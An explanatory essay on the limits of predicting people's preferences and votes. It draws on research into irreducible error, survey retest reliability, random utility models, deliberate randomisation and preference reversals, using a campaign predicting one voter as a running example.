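# Can optimising systems model or remove human unpredictability in preferences and votes?

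## What it means for people to be unpredictable

People's preferences and votes are only partly predictable. Suppose a survey firm asks a voter in March whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount on public transport, and she answers "too little". Two weeks later an interviewer asks her the same question and she answers "about right", although the bus service has barely changed. Meanwhile, a campaign wants to know how she and several million other people will vote in November.

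Many people change their answers as she did. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues asked 1,052 US adults the core questions of the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, and asked them again two weeks later. The retest agreement, or share of answers that stayed the same, was 79.5%, so about one answer in five changed. The possible reasons they give include measurement error, respondents' own uncertainty, and drift in what the survey measures. If our voter ticked the wrong box, or wavers between two answers from day to day, her change is within-person noise, the part of an answer that changes when nothing relevant has changed. If she changed her answer because her bus came on time throughout the fortnight, then something relevant did change, and somebody could have recorded it.

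The campaign is an optimising system, meaning any system, human-run or automated, that uses predictions about people to choose actions to raise a score. The campaign's score is votes. Software that recommends films is another example, with viewing time as the score, and so is a tax office that rewrites its letters until more people pay on time. Social scientists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether human variability permanently limits what such systems can do, or whether better data and models will eventually overcome it.

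### One voter, all the voters, and the result

A campaign may want to predict how a particular voter will vote or how many votes it will get in total, or it may only want to win. Arguments about predictability often treat these goals as the same, but success at one does not imply success at the others.

Suppose that 1,000 voters each have a 60% chance of choosing candidate A, independently of one another, and that nobody can learn anything more about any of them. The best guess for each voter is A, and it will be wrong 40% of the time. Yet A's total will fall between about 570 and 630 in 19 elections out of 20, because the errors in predicting individual votes mostly cancel when voters are independent. A shared shock, such as a scandal in the last week of the campaign, moves many voters the same way at once, so its effect does not average out however many voters there are. The total can also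 be harder to predict than the individual votes. If 95% of voters follow party loyalties that the campaign already knows, and those loyalties split evenly, the campaign can predict nearly every vote and still have no idea who will win.

Controlling an outcome differs from predicting it, because bringing an outcome about requires knowing what an action would change. Astronomers can predict the return of Halley's Comet but cannot affect it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without any forecast of who will open a window. Similarly, a campaign that reminds all its supporters about polling day needs to know that reminders raise turnout on average, but not which supporters would otherwise have stayed at home. In *Explanation, Prediction, And Causality*, Watts, Beck and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of knowledge when they urge social scientists to care about predictive accuracy as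 well as sound estimates of cause and effect. Where a model already performs close to the best that is possible, Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) suggest in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* that effort might be better spent on interventions that do not rely on accurate predictions.

Even if voters were proved unpredictable, someone might still be able to steer them. Control can also make prediction easier. For example, when a ballot lists only one candidate, the winner is easy to predict.

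### Preference, choice and vote

It also matters what the campaign is trying to predict. A preference is how a person ranks the options. A choice is what she does when she faces particular options at a particular moment. A vote is a choice that an electoral rule counts towards a result. Our voter may prefer a small party but choose a large one because the small one cannot win in her district. Or she may prefer the large party but not vote because her child is ill that day. A campaign that predicted her vote from her preferences alone would be wrong in both cases, even if its record of those preferences were perfect.

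Researchers can't observe preferences directly, so they infer them from people's answers and choices. Her change of answer about public transport therefore has two possible explanations. She may have a settled view and have misreported it once, in which case the campaign is missing a fact about her. Or she may never have thought about transport spending and made up an answer each time, so there was no settled view to discover.

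The usual terms for this sort of difference are epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric (or aleatory) uncertainty, which comes from chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of someone who knows no Swahili and may be exactly as unsure whether *kichwa* means head or tail as whether a coin will land heads or tails. That person can look up the word, which means head, but not the result of the toss. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), writing on the psychology of judgement in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, describe pure epistemic uncertainty as concerning a single case that is or will be true or false, where people attribute their doubt to missing information or expertise. Uncertainty about whether our voter turned out at the last election is of this kind.

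An unformed preference does not fit well under either heading. A voter with no view on transport spending may not have stable odds of answering "too little", as a coin has of landing heads, because the chance could depend on what the interviewer asked her just before. But if she reliably goes along with whatever the question suggests, a campaign that writes the questions can still predict her answers very well, even though there is no fact about what she prefers.

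### A coin toss with and without a camera

Irreducible error is the prediction error that remains for the best possible predictor given a stated set of information. Its size therefore depends on what information the predictor has. This is easiest to see with a coin toss, the textbook example of pure chance.

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*, recorded 350,757 tosses by 48 people. The coins came up heads 50.0% of the time, so an observer who sees nothing before the toss can do no better than guess. An observer who sees which side is up at the start can do slightly better, because the coins landed on that same side 50.8% of the time. That edge is worth something, about 19 dollars over a thousand one-dollar bets by their estimate. It also helps to know who is tossing. For most people the figure was close to a half, but one of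 them got the starting side in 60.1% of 2,800 tosses. (The tossers knew the hypothesis, and Bartoš and colleagues could not completely rule out that some of them influenced the result, though they thought it unlikely.)

If a coin's flight obeys ordinary mechanics, an observer who could film the launch precisely enough and calculate fast enough should be able to call most tosses before they land. The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers build a mechanical coin flipper, and a coin that it launched in exactly the same way landed in exactly the same way, as Texas Public Radio reported in *the not so random coin toss* (2004). With Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery, he then used a high-speed camera to measure how coins wobble when people toss them, and calculated the bias from the mechanics. They did not use the camera to predict individual tosses. Su's *Are Coins Fair?* estimates that detecting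 the bias by counting would take about 250,000 tosses to tell 51% from 50% with any confidence.

With the same coin, the lowest possible error rate is 50% for someone who sees nothing, 49.2% for someone who sees the starting side, about 40% for someone who also knows that the most biased person is tossing, and perhaps close to zero for someone with a good enough camera. Bartoš and colleagues advise hiding the starting position in high-stakes tosses, which makes the toss fairer by taking information away from the people betting on it.

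Researchers have made the same point about uncertainty in general. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a refined model, and aleatory if not, so the label depends partly on the modeller. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two groups of data points that overlap when plotted on one measurement. Adding a second measurement separates the groups and removes what looked like chance. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) accept that the roll of a die is random only relative to a model that ignores the microscopic detail, but point out that radioactive decay is an exception, because in standard quantum mechanics no richer model would make it predictable. It is unclear whether chance of that sort ever has much effect on a vote, and the usual arguments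 that voters are unpredictable do not depend on it.

Sometimes missing knowledge is knowledge that no one can get. In machine learning, the standard test for telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart has been whether the uncertainty can be reduced, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes this test. The secret ballot gives a simple reason to doubt it. After polling day there is a fact about how our voter voted, but the law is designed to stop the campaign from learning it.

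How predictable a vote is also depends on how far ahead the forecast is made. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2025) notes that it is easier to predict how somebody will vote at the next election than three elections from now. Hofman and colleagues warn of a related problem in studies of how posts spread online. Researchers who watch a post for a while before forecasting its final reach will usually do far better than those who forecast at the start, but they have detected its success early rather than explained what caused it. Likewise, a campaign that learns our voter's choice outside the polling station has not shown that it could have predicted that choice in March.

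### Lasting limit or missing data

Hofman and colleagues say that human behaviour ranges from highly regular to wildly unpredictable. At the regular end, they cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users, who in any given hour were at their most-visited location 70% of the time. Always guessing that location would therefore be right 70% of the time, without any model. At the other end are events such as the 2008 financial crisis, which some writers consider impossible to predict in any meaningful way. Presidential elections, stock prices and film revenues fall somewhere in the middle, and how hard they are to predict depends heavily on the details of the task.

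A poor forecast in the middle of that range is hard to interpret. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, attribute prediction error either to insufficient data and models or to inherent unpredictability. Hofman and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary worlds. In "skill world" a book or song succeeds because of its quality, so anyone who could measure that quality could predict success almost perfectly. In "luck world" quality hardly matters, and even a perfect predictor could do no better than forecast average success for everything. A forecaster with a mediocre record cannot tell from the record alone whether her data are thin or she is already doing as well as anyone could.

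Those who see a lasting limit think that voters are more like luck world, for three reasons specific to people. The first is indeterminacy, since a survey can't measure a preference that hasn't formed yet. The second is invention. People think of new arguments, found new parties and come up with compromises that nobody had listed, and a forecaster who could fully describe next year's new argument would already have invented it. The third is that people respond to reasons, including reasons they first hear the day before the vote. The philosopher Daniel Innerarity builds on this third point in an argument about democratic politics.

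People's capacity for invention is a stronger argument for their unpredictability than their responsiveness to reasons. Someone who responds reliably to good reasons is, to that extent, easy to predict. If the shop next door sells the same coat at half the price, most people can guess where she will buy it. She is hard to predict when nobody could have known beforehand which reasons would come up or how much weight she would give them.

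The opposing view is that unpredictability is just missing data. Pierre-Simon Laplace expressed it in 1814 by imagining an intellect, now known as Laplace's demon, that would know every force and every position in nature and for which "nothing would be uncertain" (quoted in Yan and Rahal). *Prediction and its limits* (Jasny and Stone, 2017), the introduction to a special section of *Science*, gives a more practical version. It reports that scientists expect elections to become increasingly predictable as methods improve and validated data accumulate, but concedes that the 2016 US presidential election showed how much the science still had to improve. Firms that sell simulated voters rely on much the same expectation.

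Yan and Rahal give the missing-data view its most careful defence. They argue that an outcome that is hard to predict from today's surveys may be easy to predict from data that nobody has yet collected, so calling it "unpredictable" is too strong. They add that researchers cannot know whether they have removed all the reducible error. This seems right, but it gives optimists limited support, because nobody can promise that outcomes are highly predictable without knowing the limit of prediction. Yan and Rahal also allow that some data may be impossible to collect and that some outcomes may be genuinely random.

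Laplace's demon is not much help to the campaign either. Even if the physics were right, it would show only that the information exists somewhere in the universe. The campaign needs information that exists before polling day and that it can collect, afford and process in time. Laplace himself thought that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from such an intellect. In practice, then, most of the disagreement that matters is about whether the facts that would settle a person's choice exist early enough, and whether anyone could obtain them. The answer probably differs between sources of unpredictability.

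Preferences and votes can be unpredictable for several reasons. A voter's answers may vary for no relevant cause, which raises the questions of why the same person chooses differently and how much of her choice is predictable at all. The campaign may lack facts about her, so it matters how much more accurate AI models become with more information, and what anyone can infer about her wants from choices that conflict. An event that affects many voters at once may make the polls wrong. The voting rule may produce no stable winner even when everyone's preferences are known. Friends and arguments may change her mind, and so may the forecast itself once she hears it. A system that cannot predict her may try to make her more predictable, or find a way to govern without her vote.

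## Measuring how much of a choice can be predicted

For laboratory choices that many people make under identical conditions, researchers can estimate quite precisely how much anyone could have improved on a mediocre forecast using the same information. This is much harder to estimate for a voter, who faces each election only once.

### Irreducible error and completeness

Suppose the campaign wants to predict our voter's answer, y, from recorded facts, x, such as her age, her district and whether she rents. It first needs a way to score mistakes. If the answer is a number, the usual score is squared error, the square of the difference between the predicted and true answers. If the answer is one of several options, the score is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

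The best possible predictor considers everyone who shares the same recorded facts and makes the prediction with the lowest average error for that group. Under squared error this is the group's average answer, and for a choice between options it is the group's most common choice. The error that remains, averaged over all the groups, is the irreducible error:

- for numbers, the average variance of y among people with the same x;
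- for options, 1 minus the average share of people with the same x who pick their group's most common option.

If 70% of the 40-year-old renters in a district say that the government spends too little on public transport, a predictor that knows only a person's age, district and that they rent will be wrong about 30% of those renters.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, use this quantity to judge theories of behaviour. They compare a model with a naive rule, such as guessing at random, and with the best possible predictor:

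completeness = (naive error − model's error) ÷ (naive error − irreducible error)

A model that does no better than the naive rule scores 0, and a model with only irreducible error left scores 1. A model that scores 1 is complete, but it can still predict badly if the recorded facts carry little information about the choice.

They use an invented example, adapted here to the campaign, to show why the raw error is not enough. Suppose the campaign knows the answers to two yes/no questions about each voter, and the four combinations are equally common. Voters with two yeses always support candidate A, and voters with two noes never do. The campaign's model gives the two answers equal weight, so it predicts a 50% chance of support from anyone with exactly one yes. In one case, that prediction is correct for both kinds of voter. In another, A has the support of 90% of those with a yes only on the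 first question and 10% of those with a yes only on the second. The model's mean squared error is 0.125 in both cases. In the first case, no model built on those two answers can do better, so the campaign needs new facts to reduce the error. In the second, a model with different weights would cut the error to 0.045.

### Estimating the best possible error with a table

Nobody can observe the best possible predictor, but Fudenberg and colleagues estimate its error with a lookup table:

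1. Put all the answers that people gave under identical conditions in one row of the table. If people are putting a value on lotteries, each lottery gets a row.
2. Split the data at random into ten parts and set one part aside.
3. Using the other nine parts, calculate the average answer in each row, or the most common choice.
4. Predict the answers in the part set aside from those row values, and record the error.
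5. Repeat until every part has had its turn, and average the ten errors.

The table makes no assumptions about how one row relates to another, so its accuracy isn't limited by any theory. Its error comes close to the irreducible error when every row has enough answers, but having too few makes the row averages unreliable and the estimated error too high. Fudenberg and colleagues had between 50 and 179 answers per row on average. In an earlier version of the work, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), they checked whether this was enough by discarding data. The error for lotteries was 69.47 with 10% of the answers, 65.68 with 70% and 65.58 with all of them, so more data of the same kind would probably have changed it little.

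They applied the method to three kinds of behaviour, and the results varied a great deal:

| What the model predicts | Naive error | Model's error | Irreducible error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value a person puts on a lottery | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| A first move in games where no move is always worse than another | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| A first move in games where one move pays much better against a random opponent | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
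| The next flip when a person imitates a coin | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

For the lotteries, 179 students in Zurich stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 gambles. The naive rule predicts the gamble's average payout. The model is cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. Its error of 68.43 means a typical miss of about eight units of money, but the theory did very well compared with what is possible for a rule that uses only the prizes and the odds. Any such rule must predict the same value for every student, and the students valued the same gamble differently. The 2019 version put the theory's error at 67.38 and its completeness at 95%. I would not read much into the difference between versions, since the standard errors are between 3 and 4.5.

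In the coin task, online workers wrote strings of eight flips that were meant to look random, and the models had to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. People switch between heads and tails too often, and the better of the two theories of this habit captured 14% of what was predictable. (The 2019 version gives 24% in its introduction but 14% in its results.) Even the best possible predictor cuts the error only from 0.25 to 0.2441, about 2%, so a better theory would not make the flips easy to predict.

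The campaign can't use this method on its voter file. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, warns that lookup tables do not suit most data from outside the laboratory. Once the campaign has recorded enough facts about its voters, each row of the table contains only one voter's single vote, which can't show how often she would have voted differently. Researchers can instead use a flexible machine-learning algorithm to approximate the best predictor, but if the algorithm predicts less accurately than the best predictor would, the theory will look more complete than it is.

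### Asking the same person twice

When a survey asks people the same question twice, the share who give the same answer both times, called retest agreement, is the accuracy of a predictor that copies each person's first answer. It is not a ceiling on prediction, because a person's first answer may be unusual for her, and a predictor that knew her usual answer would do better than one that copied the first.

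If a person gives answer k with probability p_k, independently each time, the chance that two of her answers match (her retest agreement) is Σp_k². Always predicting her most likely answer gives the highest possible accuracy, max p_k. Because Σp_k² never exceeds max p_k, this ceiling is at least as high as her retest agreement, and usually higher.

How much higher depends on how the noise is spread across people. Take a yes/no question with 80% retest agreement, and consider two populations:

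- In the first, 60% of people always give the same answer and 40% flip a coin. The coin-flippers match themselves half the time, so agreement is 60% + 20% = 80%. The best predictor is right about everyone in the fixed group and half of the others, which is also 80%.
- In the second, everyone is equally noisy and gives their usual answer with probability p. Agreement is p² + (1 − p)², which equals 80% when p = (1 + √0.6) ÷ 2, or about 88.7%. The best predictor is right 88.7% of the time.

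Every other mixture falls between these two. The campaign can't tell from the retest figure alone which population it faces. A third interview would not help, because 70% of people would give the same answer all three times in either case. The campaign would need a fourth to begin to distinguish them, since 65% would give the same answer all four times in the first population and 62% in the second.

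This assumes that the two answers are independent and that nothing relevant changed between them. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, agreement overstates how settled they are. If some people changed their minds because the buses improved, a predictor given information about the buses could exceed 88.7%. The 79.5% that Park and colleagues found over two weeks is also a retest figure, so it should not serve as an upper limit on how well a model can predict survey answers.

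Answers on a scale, such as a rating of a party from 0 to 100, need a different calculation, which treats each answer as a stable signal plus fresh noise. If S is the variance of the signal and N the variance of the noise, the same people's answers on two occasions correlate at r = S ÷ (S + N). A predictor that matched the stable signal exactly would correlate with a single answer at √r, which is higher than r because only one side of the comparison is noisy. With a retest correlation of 0.64, a predictor could therefore reach a correlation of up to 0.80. The rule comes from classical test theory, and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies it to models that predict how authentic an image looks to people.

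The same square-root rule applies when two groups of people rate the same items. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) split the raters of a set of images into two halves, and the halves' average ratings of how arousing each image was correlated at 0.69. The paper took 0.69 as the highest correlation any model could achieve, but under the square-root rule, a model that predicted the true values exactly could reach about 0.83 against either half. Using the lower figure makes models look closer to the limit than they are.

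Averaging more answers raises the ceiling because noise cancels out. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of meaning, estimates that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item when people judge items out of context, and 25 to 29 when they judge them in context. A campaign could likewise interview our voter repeatedly to learn her settled view, but it can't average her vote because she casts only one.

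### Ceilings from a handful of labels

Research on emotion in text shows that a ceiling estimate can be badly wrong when it is based on few answers. People often disagree about whether a message expresses, for example, joy or surprise, so a program that predicts a randomly chosen reader's label must sometimes fail. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) defines the lowest possible error for a message as 1 minus the share of readers who would choose the most common label. That share is the same max p_k as before, but with different readers in place of repeated interviews.

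The main dataset, GoEmotions, has only 3.41 readers per message on average, which makes the lowest possible error look smaller than it is. If half of all readers would label a message joy and the other half surprise, the lowest possible error is 50%. But any three readers will split either three to none or two to one, so the apparent minimum is 0% or 33%, and 25% on average. The available statistical corrections for this bias give different results. With seven emotion categories, Inoshita's estimates of the lowest possible error run from 25.8% to 39.1%. The classifier under test was wrong 38.8% of the time, so it could improve by 13 percentage points if the lowest estimate is right, but not at all if the highest is.

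Depending on the estimator, the irreducible share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%. A true share cannot exceed 100%, so the top of that range must be too high. The only claim Inoshita considers safe is that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible. That figure is the lowest estimate across several settings, after an allowance for careless labelling. It applies to one classifier, and a worse one would have a smaller irreducible share because it would make more avoidable mistakes. Tests on offensive language and irony gave a similar pattern. The limit applies to predictions from the text alone, and a program that was also given the reader's identity might do better.

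### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Matthew Salganik and colleagues used a mass collaboration, the Fragile Families Challenge, to test how well rich data could predict life outcomes, and reported the results in 2020. Researchers used data from a study that has followed thousands of children in 20 US cities since birth. They competed to predict six outcomes, including a child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family would be evicted. The organisers scored the entries on families whose outcomes the entrants had not seen, using R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the average every time. The best scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23 across the six outcomes (Salganik and Edin, 2024, *The unpredictability of life outcomes*).

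Such scores are hard to interpret. In *Limits to prediction*, Narayanan and Salganik (2020) recall that Salganik, a sociologist, was surprised by how low they were. Narayanan, a computer scientist, was confused by Salganik's surprise because he had no idea what scores to expect. R² compares a model with perfect prediction, whereas completeness compares it with the best prediction possible, which nobody knew in this case.

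In a follow-up study, Ian Lundberg and colleagues split the error in two:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

The irreducible error is the variance in outcomes among families with the same recorded facts. The learning error is the average squared gap between a model's prediction and the true average for such families. More examples or a better form of algorithm could reduce the learning error. The formula does not give the size of either part, and the irreducible error is hard to measure directly because, even among thousands of families, hardly any two match on every fact in a long list.

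To find out what the data had missed, the researchers interviewed young people and their carers in about 40 of the families. Salganik and Edin describe three cases, with grades on a scale from 1 to 4:

- Bella's father died, and her mother became depressed and withdrew. The model predicted an average grade of 3.06, and she got 1.50. They class this as unmeasurable, presumably because no survey can record a death before it happens.
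- Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but a neighbour got Lola ready for school, her grandparents housed them for a while and an aunt gave her mother a job. The model predicted 3.04, and she got 3.75. The survey had not measured this help.
- Hennessy fought constantly with her mother, who warned her that she might not live long, and Hennessy cried in class. The model predicted 2.71, and she got 1.25. The survey had measured the relevant facts imperfectly.

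These explanations of individual wrong predictions are vivid, but people can find a reason for almost any outcome once they know it. Interviews with about 40 families can't show how much the missing facts would improve accuracy across thousands of families.

### Does better measurement move the limit?

Lola's and Hennessy's cases count as irreducible error only because of what the survey asked, and a better questionnaire might have picked up what was missed in both. Yan and Rahal object to the label for this reason. They criticise Lundberg and colleagues in particular, who ask why some life outcomes are difficult to predict but don't add "from the information now measurable". Yan and Rahal worry that readers will conclude that better predictions could never help anyone intervene.

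Their own scheme divides the gap between a current prediction and the truth into four parts. Better measurement of the facts would close one part, better measurement of the outcome would close another, and a better model would close a third. Only the fourth, inherent randomness, would remain. They recommend that researchers vary the information available in a given task and measure how quickly each kind of error falls.

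In a small test of this kind, Fudenberg and colleagues sorted their lottery players into three groups by how they had valued five of the gambles, and then predicted their valuations of the other 45. As Yan and Rahal would expect, the five extra answers per person lowered the irreducible error, from 65.58 to 55.45, or by about 15%. The second estimate comes from fewer people and has a standard error of 6.26, so the true fall could be a good deal smaller or larger. Extra information helped much less with the imitated coin flips. Predicting from only the number of heads in the first seven flips gave an error of 0.2464, and using their exact order reduced it to 0.2441.

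Adding facts can never raise the irreducible error, so Yan and Rahal are right that the limit can move. How far it moves depends on the task. Narayanan and Salganik expect diminishing returns. For instance, they hypothesise that a longer maths test would measure a student's ability with less error, but that predictions of the score would still level off well below perfection. They also hypothesise that accidents, lottery wins and narrowly decided college admissions limit how well whole lives can be predicted.

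The objection is also weaker against the formulas than against careless summaries of them. Fudenberg and colleagues and Salganik and Edin all define irreducible error relative to the measured facts. Dropping that condition and calling an outcome unpredictable is misleading.

One of Yan and Rahal's ways to improve prediction, measuring the outcome better, offers little help with votes. It helps when a survey records a person's view badly, but a ballot counts as the voter marked it, even if she would have marked it differently the next day. Their scheme also assumes that the relation between facts and outcomes stays the same, whereas a campaign has to learn from past elections to predict one with new candidates and issues. The campaign can still collect more facts about our voter, but whether they would help depends on why her answers change, and in particular on whether the cause lasts long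 enough to record.

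## Why the same person chooses differently

Economists usually explain a change like our voter's by assuming that she has a settled value for each answer, and that what she feels at any moment is that value plus some noise. When two answers are worth nearly the same to her, the noise often decides between them. Other researchers think that people sometimes vary their answers on purpose, or that they have no settled values and work out an answer each time somebody asks. What we should expect more data to achieve depends on which explanation is right.

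### Random utility

The idea of noisy values comes from research on perception. In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone studied how people compare things such as the brightness of two lights. He observed that the same person's judgement of the same pair fluctuates, as Moscati recounts in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. In Thurstone's model, each light produces an internal impression drawn at random from a bell curve, whose centre is higher for brighter lights. The person picks the light that produces the stronger impression. The more the two curves overlap, the more often the person mistakenly picks the dimmer light.

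*Modeling Imprecision in Perception, Valuation and Choice* (Woodford, 2019) describes an experiment in which people judged at a glance which of two arrays contained more Xs. When the first array had 25 Xs, a difference of about three moved people's answers from an even split to three to one. When it had 400, the difference had to be about 32. The errors were random, but their frequency followed a regular pattern. Woodford argues that economists should treat errors in valuing goods the same way, as the best response a person can make to an imprecise internal picture of her options.

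Random utility models apply Thurstone's idea to choice. Utility here is a number for how much a person values an option, and she picks whichever option has the higher utility after noise. Duncan Luce proposed a closely related rule in 1959, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its value. Daniel McFadden developed the approach in the 1970s into a statistical method that economists and political scientists now use routinely. With one common assumption about the shape of the noise, the probability of choosing A over B is given by the logistic choice formula:

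P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B) ÷ s))

u_A and u_B are the two utilities, and s is the noise scale. If our voter's utility for "too little" is s higher than her utility for "about right", she will answer "too little" with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. The probability is 62% if the difference is half s and 95% if it is three times s.

In the first case, even a campaign that knew her utilities and noise scale exactly would predict her choice wrongly 27% of the time, and she would match her own previous answer only 61% of the time. But the campaign would know which questions she was likely to waver on, and it could use that. Suppose an advertisement raises the utility of candidate A by a tenth of s. An indifferent voter becomes 2.5 percentage points more likely to choose A, while one who already preferred A by three times s becomes less than half a point more likely. If the advertisement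 moves everyone's utility equally, it has the most influence on the voters whose choices are hardest to predict.

### Experiments that repeat the question

Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee ran one of the first experiments of this kind at Harvard in 1949, with ten students and five National Guardsmen. As Moscati describes it, they displayed a poker hand and offered a prize of between 2.5 cents and $5.07 to anyone who could beat it by rolling five dice. A player could refuse the bet, or accept and risk losing five cents. They repeated the same offers and recorded how often each player accepted. They called a player indifferent to a bet if he took it half the time.

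They concluded that preference comes in degrees, and that people are less consistent than the economic theory of the day assumed. One student was so erratic that they could not estimate his utilities. For the others, they used the simple bets to predict choices between more complicated ones. They judged the predictions right in general direction but "not so good as might be hoped".

Later experiments used more questions. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Orme and Hey (1994) gave people 100 choices between pairs of options on two separate occasions and used the answers to compare rival theories of risky choice. In *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning*, Sifar and Srivastava had 58 students choose between risky and safe options and repeated each problem one or two weeks later. They measured consistency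 with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when the answers agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. The median student scored 0.25, which would mean giving the same answer about 63% of the time if the risky and safe options were equally popular.

This figure is low, but the study was likely to produce a low one. The two options in each problem had matched average payoffs, so many choices were close, and the students were not playing for money. Published models also agree with people's choices better than those people agree with themselves. Sifar and Srivastava find this odd, but a good model can do it because retest agreement doesn't limit how accurately a model can predict choices.

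In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) added a test that makes simple inattention a less likely explanation. They gave 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, ten choices between lotteries. In some pairs one lottery was obviously better. In others neither was, such as a choice between a lottery that paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chances and one that paid between 32 and 56. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar. In the first part of the experiment, each choice came up three times without warning, with other questions in between, and 90 per cent of the students switched at least once. In a later part, the students were told that the same question would appear three times in a row, and 71 per cent still switched.

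Between a third and a half of the students changed their answer on any one of the hard questions, while almost nobody did so on the easy ones. Raising the stakes tenfold on one hard question made little difference, since half of a new group still switched. In further short experiments, 34% of people switched when choosing between payments at different dates and 42% when dividing money among participants.

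### Mistakes or hedging

Agranov and Ortoleva think that most of their students were randomising deliberately when they gave different answers to a question they knew was the same. The experimenters paid for only one decision, picked at random, so a student who chose the first lottery once and the second twice had in effect given herself a one-in-three chance of playing the first. Someone who is unsure how cautious to be might prefer that mixture to either lottery alone.

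When the experimenters offered to toss a coin for the students for one token, 29% paid at least once. In a questionnaire, most of those who had switched on consecutive questions said they had done so deliberately, often to hedge. In a later experiment, *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), Agranov and Ortoleva let people randomise on every row of a list in which one option gradually improved, and most people did so on most questions. Their survey, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), reports that people who like to randomise in one kind of decision tend to like it in others.

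Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, accept that some people like to randomise but doubt that this explains ordinary inconsistency. They first object that the earlier experiment used only hard pairs, which were very close in utility, and easy pairs, which were far apart. Random utility alone could therefore explain why people chose differently on the two kinds of pair. They ran a new experiment with 57 pairs, using 20 to estimate each person's utilities and the other 37 to test the estimates. Most of those 37 had utility differences between those of the earlier hard and easy pairs. People became less consistent as the utility difference shrank.

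If people switch choices to get a mixture they want, the mixture they request when offered one should match the proportions in their repeated choices. The same experiment compared the two, and they did not match. In another experiment by the same researchers, 165 of 221 people never chose a coin toss that cost money, and the group as a whole chose it only 4.5% of the time.

When the same question returns after an interval, which is the case that matters most to surveys, the evidence favours errors in evaluation. Error is a harder explanation to defend when people switch answers despite being told that the question will be repeated several times in a row, unless their valuations change from one minute to the next. Agranov and Ortoleva admit that their data cannot exclude this. The questionnaire does not settle the matter either, because people who have just been inconsistent may invent a sensible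 reason for it.

A forecaster would treat errors in evaluation differently from deliberate hedging. Errors should be roughly independent from one occasion to the next, so recent answers help only by revealing the person's usual preference. A deliberate hedger may balance her choices by doing the opposite of what she did last time, and a forecaster who noticed the pattern could predict her choices better than one who knew only how often she picks each option. In a single vote she has no series to balance, but she could still toss a coin in the polling booth, and the campaign might predict that she would toss it but not the result.

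### Preferences made up on the spot

Random utility and deliberate randomising both assume that a person has preferences before anyone asks about them. Experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on this. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, they asked people to choose between a bet with a high chance of winning and one with a larger prize, and later to put a price on each bet separately. People who chose the bet with the better chance of winning often put a higher price on the other one.

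Slovic and Lichtenstein attribute the reversal to differences in how people price bets and choose between them. Someone setting a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts downwards for the odds, usually by too little, so she overprices the bet with the big prize. The size of the prize influences her less when she chooses between bets. Many psychologists concluded that people construct their preferences when a task requires them, using whatever method the task suggests. On that view, asking our voter the same question more often would not uncover a real preference, but the format of the question would still help to predict her answer.

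O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that reversals are weaker evidence for this view than they appear. Suppose a person mildly prefers the safer bet, and her pricing is noisier than her choosing. She might pick the safer bet 90% of the time but price it higher only 60% of the time. Her answers would often conflict, although her preference never changed. Under the paper's weakest assumptions, stable preferences require only that both figures lie on the same side of 50%.

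O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to 323 earlier experiments and 424 more recent ones. In 70–80% of the experiments, people chose the safer option more often than their prices implied, as Slovic and Lichtenstein would expect. Yet even under their strictest assumptions about noise, O'Donoghue and colleagues could rule out stable preferences in only 20% of the first group and 12% of the second. When they used data that linked each person's choices to her own prices, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 datasets, although the deviations had no consistent direction overall. These rejections might also mean that their assumptions about noise were wrong. Noise therefore cannot explain all the inconsistency, but people do not always distort their preferences in the way the original experiments suggested.

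Political scientists have had a similar argument about surveys for longer. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Their answers were about as similar after four years as after two, which suggests that people were not gradually changing their minds. On one question, whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the answers fitted a population in which a minority held fixed views and everyone else answered as if tossing a coin. Converse concluded that many survey answers express no attitude.

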